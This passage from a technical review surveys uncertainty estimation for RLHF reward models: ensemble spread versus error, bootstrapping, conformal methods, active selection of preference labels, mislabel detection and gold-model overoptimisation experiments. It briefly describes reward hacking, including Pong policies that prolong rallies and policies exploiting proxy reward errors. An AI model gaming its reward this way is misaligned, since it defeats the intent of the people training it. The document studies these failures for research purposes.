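5. Measure the ensemble's error on that comparison by the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.
6. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the variance and the error.

For an oracle probability $q$ and an ensemble prediction $p$, the divergence with the oracle's distribution first is

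$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

If the oracle gives 90%, a prediction of 70% has an error of 0.12 and a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.37. The oracle's probabilities are the truth by construction, so randomness in the labels doesn't count as ensemble error. The test is easier than real use because all the labels come from one source that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and because the ensemble isn't penalised for any bias it shares with the oracle.

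The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. If the two quantities are related as in a bivariate Gaussian distribution, then of two comparisons that differ in spread, the one with the larger spread also has the larger error about 62% of the time at a correlation of 0.36 and 58% at 0.25, compared with 50% by chance. Gleave and Irving conclude that the spread explains at most 13% of the variance in error, which is 0.36 squared. Because the correlation uses ranks, the 13% strictly applies to the ranking of the errors, not their size.

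Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would fall well short of a correlation of 1. Uncertainty describes how large an error is likely to be, and the actual error on a very uncertain comparison may happen to be small. If two comparisons have independent Gaussian errors centred on zero, and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, the more uncertain comparison has the larger error only

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2\approx 70\%$$

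of the time.

The increase from 0.25 to 0.36 also gives a rough idea of how much larger ensembles could help. A spread estimated from three members is very noisy, which lowers the correlation. If this noise is the only reason small ensembles did worse, and if members' scores are Gaussian and the true spreads log-normal, an unlimited ensemble would reach a correlation of about 0.37. These assumptions are crude, but the estimate counts against Gleave and Irving's suggestion that thousands of members might be enough. It also suggests that 0.36 is better than it looks, because under the same assumptions even a perfect measure of uncertainty would reach only about 0.5. The correlation was still too low to be useful in practice in their own application, where choosing comparisons by their spread did no better than choosing at random.

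### Whether resampling adds anything to new seeds

Gleave and Irving ran the oracle test with and without bootstrap weights. Without them, the members differed only in their seeds. The correlation was generally a little higher with the weights, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped at all three model sizes, and the number of members mattered more. Two methods can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For independent estimates with equal standard errors, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9. Resampling may therefore have a small benefit in this setting, though the experiment rules out a large one.

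Research on neural networks outside reward modelling had already cast doubt on resampling. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularised reseeded ensembles, reports that the bootstrap can hurt performance because it leaves each network with fewer distinct data points. Its ensembles used the whole dataset, and random initial weights and shuffling were enough for good performance. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested whether the missing data points were to blame, and found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler baselines even after adjusting for the share of distinct points. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that bootstrapped ensembles did worse in every experiment, because the extra diversity didn't make up for the individual networks'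 loss of accuracy.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, replied that Nixon and colleagues had used small ensembles and data with little label noise, and had scored predictions one input at a time. They argue for scoring joint predictions, which give the probability of a whole set of labels. Joint predictions reflect disagreement among members that the average prediction for a single label hides. If ten people label the same comparison, an ensemble whose two members both predict 50% gives ten identical labels a probability of about 0.2%. If the members instead predict 5% and 95%, the average for a single label is still 50%, but the probability of ten identical labels is about 60%.

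In their experiments on small synthetic classification problems, no ensemble was distinguishable from a single network when the researchers scored predictions one label at a time. Differences appeared only when they scored joint predictions of several labels. Adding an untrained random network to each ensemble member, the method of Osband and colleagues described earlier, improved the joint predictions considerably. Bootstrapping did not improve them further when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they used the same settings for every problem.

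Bootstrapping was more useful when some labels were noisier than others. When Dwaracherla and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in one class and none in the other, bootstrapping improved the joint predictions even after tuning. Extending the earlier one-weight example to two weights shows why. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and 99 noisy readings, with a noise variance of 1 for the first weight and 9 for the second. The correct standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.29. An ensemble with random prior weights but no variation in the data gives 0.01 and 0.08. Making the random prior draws ten times larger corrects the first value but raises the second to 0.83, almost three times the correct value. Varying the data by the right amount for each noise level corrects both.

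Preference data have this uneven noise. Gleave and Irving describe the randomness of labels in their summary data as highly variable between comparisons and often large enough to obscure epistemic uncertainty. Bootstrapping should therefore have helped them, but it helped little, plausibly because they measured correlation one comparison at a time and because their bootstrap weights of 0 or 2 remove half of each member's data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that an ensemble of ten with the same bootstrap weights did worse than one without bootstrapping.

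They also tried less variable weights, keeping each example with probability $\pi$ and weighting it by $1/\pi$. With uneven label noise on CIFAR-10, keeping 75% or 90% of the examples clearly improved joint predictions, and keeping 90% also improved predictions for single labels. The weights have a variance of $(1-\pi)/\pi$, which is 1 when $\pi$ is 0.5 but only 0.11 when it is 0.9. In a large sample, keeping 90% of the data would therefore give about a third of the correct sampling standard deviation. A developer who only ranks inputs by uncertainty can ignore this, but one who subtracts the standard deviation from a reward would have to scale it up first.

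### The shared pretrained model as an explanation

Gleave and Irving suspect that the correlation between disagreement and error was low because the ensemble members shared a pretrained model. This explanation assumes that sharing a model removes disagreement and that the missing disagreement would have pointed to errors. Their experiment couldn't test either assumption because no ensemble mixed pretrained models.

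In the T5 experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models disagreed more often when they were pretrained separately, which supports the claim that sharing a pretrained model reduces disagreement. But the experiments didn't measure whether disagreement between separately pretrained models is better at predicting which comparisons they are likely to get wrong.

Other causes may also have contributed. In synthetic experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, reseeded ensembles shared no pretrained model, yet their joint predictions were much worse than those of ensembles with untrained random networks. Reseeding alone can therefore be inadequate even when every layer starts from different weights. The summarisation task is also narrow, as Gleave and Irving acknowledge, and if the model is about equally uncertain everywhere, no uncertainty measure can rank the comparisons well. A direct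 test would repeat the oracle experiment with separately pretrained members, keeping their number and accuracy the same.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

In February 2026, *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on current language models:

- 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone.
- Eight LoRA adapters, each with its own head.
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, in a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains the policy itself on comparisons, and the reward is implied by how far training changes the probability of a response.
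- A Bayesian linear head, which uses a Laplace approximation on a frozen backbone.

The researchers started with open Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and with Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models already tuned for reward prediction. They trained each method on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. All members of an ensemble trained on the same comparisons, so the study provides no evidence about resampling.

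Each method gives a response an interval of plausible scores, $r\pm\beta u$, where $r$ is the predicted score and $u$ is its estimated uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap, meaning their scores differ by more than $\beta(u_1+u_2)$. For example, with $\beta=2$, scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and an uncertainty of 0.3 on each, the intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1, so the prediction is confident. If each uncertainty is 0.5, the intervals overlap and the prediction is not confident. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong.

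*RewardUQ* combines these rates with the accuracy $w$ into a ranking score,

$$\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-w)+0.2w}.$$

The table applies it to three invented models that each get 80% of comparisons right.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when not confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
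| Useful intervals | 45% | 5% | 90% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Intervals unrelated to error | 40% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 0.20 |
| No uncertainty estimate | 80% | 20% | 80% | None in this group | 0.40 |

The ranking score can't show on its own whether an uncertainty estimate is useful, because a model that treats every prediction as certain gets the same score as one whose intervals separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the ranking score involves trade-offs. The two underlying rates are more informative, but they also depend on more than the spread. Predictions are more often right when the gap between the reward scores is large, so even intervals of one fixed width would produce a better confident-true rate than chance. A fixed-width baseline would show how much the spread adds.

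The study also checks the calibration of the bounds on each preference probability. Suppose the average upper bound in one bin is 70%. If the responses in that bin win 75% of the time, the bin contributes an error of 5 percentage points, weighted by its size, but if they win 60% of the time, it contributes nothing. This error was below 0.04 for most methods and settings, and the ordinary calibration error was usually below 0.10. Very wide intervals would also have a low bound error, since an upper bound of 100% can never be too low. A low bound error is therefore a good sign only if the model is also confident reasonably often.

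The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by an AI model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Bound error also rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, possibly because of overfitting.

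The choice of starting model had a large effect. Starting from Skywork consistently improved accuracy and the confident-true rate, especially for the two methods with a frozen backbone. When the researchers started from generic Qwen3 models, those two methods did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which can adjust the rest of the network. Most earlier studies used generic starting models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that a different starting model could have improved their results.

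This result complicates the idea that too little diversity is the main problem, because heads on a tuned, frozen backbone scored well despite having very little room to differ. However, the Skywork models had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 100 to 400 times as many as the new heads. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better predictions rather than a better estimate of where they fail.

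The methods also used different interval widths, with $\beta=2$ for the small heads and dropout and $\beta=0.5$ for the Bayesian head. These widths do not correspond to the same confidence level, and changing them would change both confident rates. Setting each width so that every method is confident on the same share of comparisons would allow a fairer test of their accuracy on the comparisons where each is confident.

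### Ensembles compared with conformal methods

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, come closer to such a comparison. They rank the test responses by each method's uncertainty, then compare the method's prediction error on the least uncertain half with its error on a random half. The targets are numerical ratings of single responses, such as ratings of helpfulness, so the scores have no arbitrary offset.

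The study compares ordinary deep ensembles and packed ensembles with conformal methods. Packed ensembles fit several small networks inside one larger network. Conformal methods use held-out data to set the width of their intervals. In conformalised quantile regression, for example, a model predicts a low and a high quantile of the rating for each response. The method then adjusts all the intervals by the same amount so that they contain about 90% of the held-out ratings.

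Pan and colleagues also propose a method called UARM. It predicts many quantiles, which divide the possible ratings into bands of equal estimated probability. For each held-out response, it counts how many neighbouring bands it needs to cover the actual rating, using the narrowest run of each length. It then picks the count that covers 90% of the held-out ratings. The uncertainty of a new response is the width of its narrowest run of that many bands.

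The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) on the selected half and, in brackets, $R^2$, the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 (0.357) | 1.481 (0.563) | 0.173 (0.850) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 (0.395) | 0.473 (0.632) | 0.110 (0.881) |
| Packed ensemble | 0.476 (0.462) | 0.491 (0.710) | 0.103 (0.905) |
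| Split conformal | 0.544 (0.378) | 1.345 (0.609) | 0.159 (0.866) |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.432 (0.409) | 0.406 (0.623) | 0.147 (0.881) |
| CLEAR, a recent conformal method | 0.396 (0.521) | 0.432 (0.770) | 0.060 (0.940) |
| UARM | 0.387 (0.543) | 0.383 (0.794) | 0.013 (0.985) |

Mean squared error (MSE) was 29% to 68% lower in the half of responses that the deep ensemble selected than in a random half. But much of the largest reduction, on UltraFeedback, arose because the selected responses had true ratings that were closer together, which makes a small squared error easier to achieve. The variance of the true ratings (MSE divided by $1-R^2$) was 3.39 in the random half and 1.29 in the selected half. The unexplained share of that variance fell only from 44% to 37%. The ensemble's spread therefore carries information about error, but less than the MSE alone suggests.

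Neither family of methods was consistently better. Deep ensembles beat conformalised quantile regression on PKU-SafeRLHF when measured by MSE but lost to it on UltraFeedback, while CLEAR beat both ensembles on every dataset by both measures. Split conformal prediction did little better than the random half. It is a simple method designed for correct coverage on average, which, as in the calibration example, doesn't ensure that it can identify which individual predictions are unreliable.

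The test also favours methods that estimate total uncertainty. The difference between a rating and a prediction includes noise in the rating, which conformal intervals cover but the spread of an ensemble leaves out by design. An ensemble could therefore measure epistemic uncertainty perfectly and still score worse on this test. The oracle experiment avoids this problem by comparing predictions with known probabilities instead of individual labels.

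UARM had the best result in every column, but its designers ran the comparison and the results have no error bars. Its lead over CLEAR is large on PKU-SafeRLHF and small on HelpSteer, where its MSE was 0.387 against CLEAR's 0.396. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, in which responses get high reward without being better. Their experiments only test predictions on fixed datasets, and they leave broader tests with reinforcement learning to future work.

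### Responses from an optimised policy

None of these tests uses responses selected for high reward. Gleave and Irving's news summaries came from a different source than the training data, but no policy had been optimised against the ensemble to produce them. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of policy training.

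Optimisation changes which errors matter, because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent Gaussians with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ensemble with a spread of exactly 1 on every response would do well on a held-out test, since the error would lie within two spreads of zero 95% of the time. If a policy then returns the highest-scoring of 16 responses, that response scores about 2.5 on average, and half of that is error. Its error exceeds two spreads about 18% of the time, although the reward model and the spread have not changed.

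Reinforcement learning can also produce kinds of response that no held-out set contains. Conformal guarantees assume that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and Pan and colleagues warn that severe changes during policy optimisation may make their intervals less reliable. An ensemble needs no calibration set, but its spread helps with these responses only if its members disagree about the ones they overrate.

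## Experiments on choosing and cleaning preference data

Gleave and Irving estimate that labelling 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. If developers could use an ensemble's spread to pick out the comparisons most worth labelling, they could train an equally good reward model with fewer labels. Choosing training data this way is called active learning, and the usual baseline is labelling comparisons at random.

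### How an ensemble picks a comparison

The basic procedure is:

1. Gather a pool of unlabelled comparisons.
2. For each comparison, compute every member's win probability $p_k$ for the first response.
3. Send people the comparisons on which these probabilities vary most.
4. Add the new labels to the dataset, retrain the ensemble and repeat.

A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, needs only one reward model and picks the comparisons where its prediction is closest to 50%. Its weakness is that many of these comparisons are true toss-ups. If two equally plausible ensemble members both predict 50% on a pair, the label is no evidence for either. If one predicts 5% and the other 95%, a single label makes one 19 times as plausible as the other.

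Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, measure this difference with a rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It scores a pair by

$$U=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. The average prediction is 50% on both pairs, so $H(\bar p)$ is 1 bit for each. When both members predict 50%, the second term is also 1 bit and the score is zero. When they predict 5% and 95%, the second term is 0.29 and the score is 0.71 bits. Predictions of 40% and 60% score only 0.03.

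Melo and colleagues treat BALD as equivalent to choosing the pairs with the highest variance in predicted win probability, but the two methods can rank pairs differently. If two ensemble members predict 1% and 11%, the variance is the same as if they predict 45% and 55%, but the BALD score is about five times as high because one member gives the unlikely result 11 times the probability that the other does.

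Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and treats its scores as correct. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) applies this to an ensemble of language models, sampling one model per prompt to write both responses. With an ensemble of reward models, double Thompson sampling takes the top-scoring response from one random member, then keeps drawing members until one gives a different response the highest score.

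Suppose seven of ten ensemble members rank response A first, two rank B first and one ranks C first. Double Thompson sampling then compares A with B 64% of the time, A with C 31% and B with C 5%. It almost never selects a response that no member ranks first, even if the members disagree widely about how bad it is. Choosing by variance could use many labels on that response.

### Selection in robotics tasks and Atari games

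In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors, each on its own bootstrap sample. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those with the highest variance across the predictors. To test this selection rule, they repeated the training with random pairs, using 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program supplied these labels by choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

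They call the variance a crude approximation and report that selecting by it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving read the results as showing improvement in about three quarters of the tasks, which would leave about four of the 15 without improvement. A variance estimated from three ensemble members is also very noisy. If every pair had the same true variance and the predictions were Gaussian, the highest tenth of the estimates would still average 3.3 times the true variance.

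The timing of the queries also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the predictors captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on without end.

Better selection could not have saved much money in these tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Comparing summaries is much slower, and 5,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours.

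### A null result on summaries

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested active learning on summaries, using existing human labels for the Reddit dataset. They trained 417-million-parameter reward models on up to 4,096 labels, choosing each labeled comparison from 16 random ones. They compared random choice with uncertainty sampling, highest variance and a form of Thompson sampling. Over five seeds, no rule produced significantly more accurate reward models than random choice, whether the test summaries came from Reddit or from news articles.

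They mainly blame the quality of the spread, which had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with error in their oracle test. As a rough estimate, if the value of a label is normally distributed across comparisons, the comparison chosen from each pool of 16 would average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean with a perfect measure. With a measure whose correlation is 0.36, it would average 0.64 above, about a third of the possible benefit.

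The experiment may have been too imprecise to detect a benefit of that size. When Gleave and Irving trained the same size of model on all 92,858 comparisons, it agreed with 61.8% of the human test labels (95% interval ±3 points). Training on the whole dataset therefore raised agreement about 12 points above the 50% expected from random guessing, so variation between seeds could easily hide the effect of choosing 4,096 labels slightly better.

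Their version of Thompson sampling picks the comparison with the highest predicted reward according to one randomly chosen ensemble member. The 16 comparisons generally come from different prompts, so that member's arbitrary per-prompt offsets can decide the choice.

The contrast with the 2017 results also has several possible explanations. Christiano and colleagues tested selection with labels without human error, while Gleave and Irving's labels were noisy. The earlier reward predictors were also small networks trained from random weights, so they did not share a pretrained model. Gleave and Irving also suggest that the comparisons in their dataset may have been about equally informative, and that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative than existing ones.

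### Later experiments on language models

Three later studies bear on these explanations. Melo and colleagues used the same summary data and human labels as Gleave and Irving. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) chose which responses to compare while training a reward model on simulated labels. In March 2026, Melikidze and colleagues used *ActiveUltraFeedback* to build whole preference datasets, with a language model as the judge. The table gives the baselines and how many labels each study saved.

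| Study | Source of labels | Baseline | Disagreement alone | Best rules using an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | People | Random comparisons from the dataset | No saving on Reddit summaries, some gain on news | 33% fewer labels on Reddit, 68% fewer on news |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | A reward model | Two random responses from one language model | Strong at first, then far behind the best rule | About 90% fewer |
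| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Two random responses from a pool of 30 models | Worse policies, similar reward models | About 83% fewer for policies, a third fewer for reward models |

#### Redundant comparisons

Melo and colleagues argue that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement fails when labels arrive in large batches. Similar comparisons get similar disagreement scores, and the scores do not change until the ensemble retrains, so the batch fills up with near-duplicates. In their experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct.

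Their remedy adds a second term that favours unfamiliar prompts. The rule picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\left[\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right].$$

A language model turns each prompt into a vector with $d$ entries. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count $n(x)$ is the number of selected prompts within $D(x)/2$ of the prompt. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. Selecting a prompt raises $n(x)$ for nearby prompts and lowers their scores, even before the ensemble retrains.

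With this rule, nearly every batch contained only distinct prompts until the supply of about 14,000 began to run out. The rule needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same log-likelihood on Reddit test data. At Gleave and Irving's rate, that would save about 2,750 hours of work on 100,000 comparisons. On news summaries, which were not in the training pool, it needed 68% fewer labels. Melo and colleagues report that both terms contributed, so the benefit did not come from prompt diversity alone. The rule could still waste labels on nonsensical prompts if the language model gives them widely scattered vectors.

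BALD alone did no better than random choice on Reddit summaries. This independently replicates the 2022 null result with a more sensitive measure than accuracy, so imprecision is less likely to be the whole explanation. Redundancy also explains Gleave and Irving's result less well than BALD's, because they picked each comparison from its own random pool of 16, which makes near-duplicates less likely than picking a large batch from the entire dataset.

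#### The shared pretrained model

Melo and colleagues used small networks on top of one frozen language model, so their ensemble members had even more in common than Gleave and Irving's. Their combined rule still reduced the number of labels needed. The reduction stayed at 31% to 33% when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter base model with one of 70 or 140 billion parameters, and BALD alone again gave no reduction.

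Dwaracherla and colleagues also used a shared, frozen model, Google's language model Gemini Nano. They trained an ensemble of ten small networks on top of it, with a penalty that kept each network near its own starting weights. All ten trained on the same labels, so the experiment did not test resampling. The results show that an ensemble can reduce the number of labels needed even when its members are not pretrained separately, though more varied members might reduce it further.

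#### The available pairs and the goal

For each prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues drew 100 responses from Gemini Nano and picked two to compare, so they were not limited to a fixed set of comparisons. They sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. To evaluate the learned reward, they used it to select the best of 100 responses to new prompts, and averaged the results over five seeds.

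With about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling matched the performance that randomly chosen pairs reached with 30,000. Choosing the pair with the highest variance worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this method keeps collecting information that does not help identify the best responses.

Part of the gain could come from comparing better responses, which does not require an ensemble. To check this, the experiments included a rule that favours responses with high scores from a single reward model. It was the best of the tested rules that did not use uncertainty estimates, but double Thompson sampling did much better. The single model and the ensemble were about equally good at predicting individual labels, so a more accurate average prediction is unlikely to explain the difference. The ensemble was much better at predicting two labels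 jointly, which depends on what its members disagree about.

Label noise did not prevent these savings. Two simulated labels for the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average, while human labellers of Reddit summaries agreed about 71% of the time. But the simulated labels were all based on one reward function. Human labellers have biases and stable differences in taste that this experiment leaves out, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to them.

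Gleave and Irving's suggestion about newly written pairs therefore looks plausible. An ensemble choosing among 100 responses can find a comparison that a fixed dataset may not contain. The goal also changed from predicting preferences on ordinary pairs to identifying the best of many responses, and double Thompson sampling concentrates labels on that task.

### Choosing pairs with a large difference in quality

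Melikidze and colleagues found that the same rule can do harm when the dataset will be used to train other models. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, they generated responses with 30 open models from 12 families and selected two for comparison. A large language model scored both on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred. They then trained a new reward model on the resulting dataset and, separately, finetuned a policy on it with DPO.

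The table shows how much selected rules improved on the starting model. Policy scores are averages over four benchmarks, and reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues consider a difference significant if it is at least 0.008 for policies or 0.02 for reward models.

| Rule | Pair it looks for | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
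| InfoMax | The most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that may be best and one that may be worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | The judge's highest and lowest scores | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Selecting the most uncertain preference gave a worse policy than random choice, but its reward model was better by 0.019, just under the threshold. Double Thompson sampling was worse on both measures. It often compared two strong responses, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that such close comparisons give a weak, noisy training signal.

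The two rules they designed are meant to select pairs of responses with large score differences. Double reverse Thompson sampling picks the response that scores highest in one random draw of the scores and the response that scores lowest in another. DeltaUCB adds a multiple of both responses' spreads to their score difference and picks the pair with the highest total. With a multiplier of 1, a pair with a difference of 3 and spreads of 0.2 each gets 3.4, while a pair with a difference of 1 and spreads of 1.5 each gets 4.0. The rule therefore picks the less certain pair, because its true difference might be larger.

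There is also a statistical reason why large differences can be informative. Take a reward model with a single weight whose true value is 1, and let $z$ be the difference between two responses on its one feature. The information that a label provides about the weight is

$$z^2\,p(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(z).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the prediction is 50%, but in this model that happens only when $z$ is zero, where the label provides no information. The product peaks at $z\approx2.4$, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. A label there provides about 7.5 times as much information as one at $z=0.5$, where the better response wins 62% of the time. Real reward models have many weights that can cancel one another, so the best probability varies, but the example shows why pairs near 50% can be poor choices.

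With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better policies than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection. The procedure reduces only annotation, since it still generates 30 responses to every prompt.

It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from the spread. MaxMin did nearly as well as both new rules without an ensemble, but it required the judge to score all 30 responses to each prompt. An ensemble's mean score might also be enough to find a strong response and a weak one. Pairing the responses with the highest and lowest mean scores would be a useful baseline, because it would need no more labels than the new rules.

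The ranking also depends on how the data are used. The new rules produced better policies than the original preference data on three further sets of prompts, but the original data trained better reward models on two of them, both of which included a dataset curated for reward modelling. When IPO or SimPO replaced DPO, the new rules remained among the best. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better than they had with DPO, but only with large datasets. A language model supplied every label, so these experiments do not measure how much human annotation the rules would save.

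### Disagreement as an exploration bonus

In control tasks, a policy produces the clips that people compare. If it keeps repeating similar behaviour, no selection rule can find a varied set of comparisons. Liang and colleagues (2022) address this in a method called RUNE, which gives the policy an exploration bonus where the members of a reward ensemble disagree. In general, such a bonus can take the form

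$$\bar r+c\,s,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward, $s$ is the spread and $c$ is positive.

Suppose $c$ is 0.5. A familiar behaviour with a mean reward of 2.0 and a spread of 0.2 gets a reward of $2.0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 2.1$. An unfamiliar one with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1.6 gets $1.5 + 0.5 \times 1.6 = 2.3$, so the policy shifts towards it and people label clips of it. If their labels lower its mean to 1.0 and its spread to 0.2, its reward falls to $1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1.1$ and the policy shifts away from it.

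A bonus might have helped in McKinney and colleagues' grid experiment, where the comparisons barely covered the outer half. It would have sent the samplers to any cells on which the ensemble members disagreed, and new comparisons could have corrected the scores there. The bonus is useful only while labels are still arriving. Once labelling stops, it steers the policy towards behaviour whose reward is poorly known, so the developer needs to reduce $c$ to zero before training the final policy.

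### Finding mislabelled comparisons

Ensembles can also check labels that people have already given. Wang and colleagues (2024), in the second part of *Secrets of RLHF*, have several reward models vote on each comparison to find likely mistakes. One way to count the votes is to average the members' score differences in favour of the recorded choice:

$$m_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x_i,y_i^+)-r_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

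A strongly negative $m_i$ means that, on average, the members score the response that the labeller rejected higher than the one the labeller chose. If their spread is also small, nearly all of them contradict the label.

Ensemble members may have memorised a wrong label during training, which would hide the mistake. Bootstrap ensembles can avoid this problem because each comparison is missing from some members' training data. With ten members, about 3.7 on average have not seen a given comparison in an ordinary bootstrap, and 5 on average with coin-toss weights. Counting only those members' votes removes the direct effect of the label. In a reseeded ensemble, every member sees every comparison unless the developer holds out part of the data.

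Reversing every label that the ensemble contradicts can make a dataset worse. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the ensemble picks the right response on 80% of comparisons, whether or not the label is correct. It contradicts 26% of the labels: 8% that are wrong and 18% that are right. Reversing them all would raise the error rate from 10% to 20%, because every label would then match the ensemble's prediction, which is wrong 20% of the time.

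The vote is more useful where the members are reliable. On a subset where the ensemble is right 98% of the time, with the same 10% of labels wrong, about 84% of the contradicted labels are mistakes. Reversing every contradicted label would lower the error rate there from 10% to 2%. The size of the vote and the spread can help identify such a subset, but checking a sample by hand is the only direct way to know how reliable the members are on it.

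A minority opinion can also look like a mistake. In the earlier example, 280 of 400 annotators preferred response A and 120 preferred B. An accurate ensemble predicts that A wins, so it contradicts all 120 votes for B, although those annotators may have reported their preferences correctly. Reversing their labels would turn a 70% win rate into 100% and leave the Bradley-Terry model with no finite best fit. *RewardUQ* mentions a gentler use of uncertainty, which weights comparisons by their estimated quality. This keeps some of the minority's influence, but the result still depends on how well the quality estimate distinguishes careless labels from sincere disagreement.

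## Policy optimisation against a simulated true reward

Finding where overoptimisation begins would take a very large number of human labels, because people would have to compare responses at many stages of training for every reward model tested. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the people.

### The gold-model design

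The experiment works as follows:

1. Take a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treat its scores as the true reward. This is the gold reward model.
2. Have a policy write two responses to each prompt, and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. Train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels.
4. Optimise a policy against one proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.
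5. Score the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As optimisation went on, gold scores rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

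where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors in the proxy cancel it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak comes at a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and the gain disappears at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

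Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could optimise against them for longer. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. It only made the policy stop diverging sooner, as early stopping would, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error alone cannot explain the fall in gold scores. If each proxy score were the gold score $X$ plus independent Gaussian noise $Z$, a fixed share of every gain in proxy score would be real,

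$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

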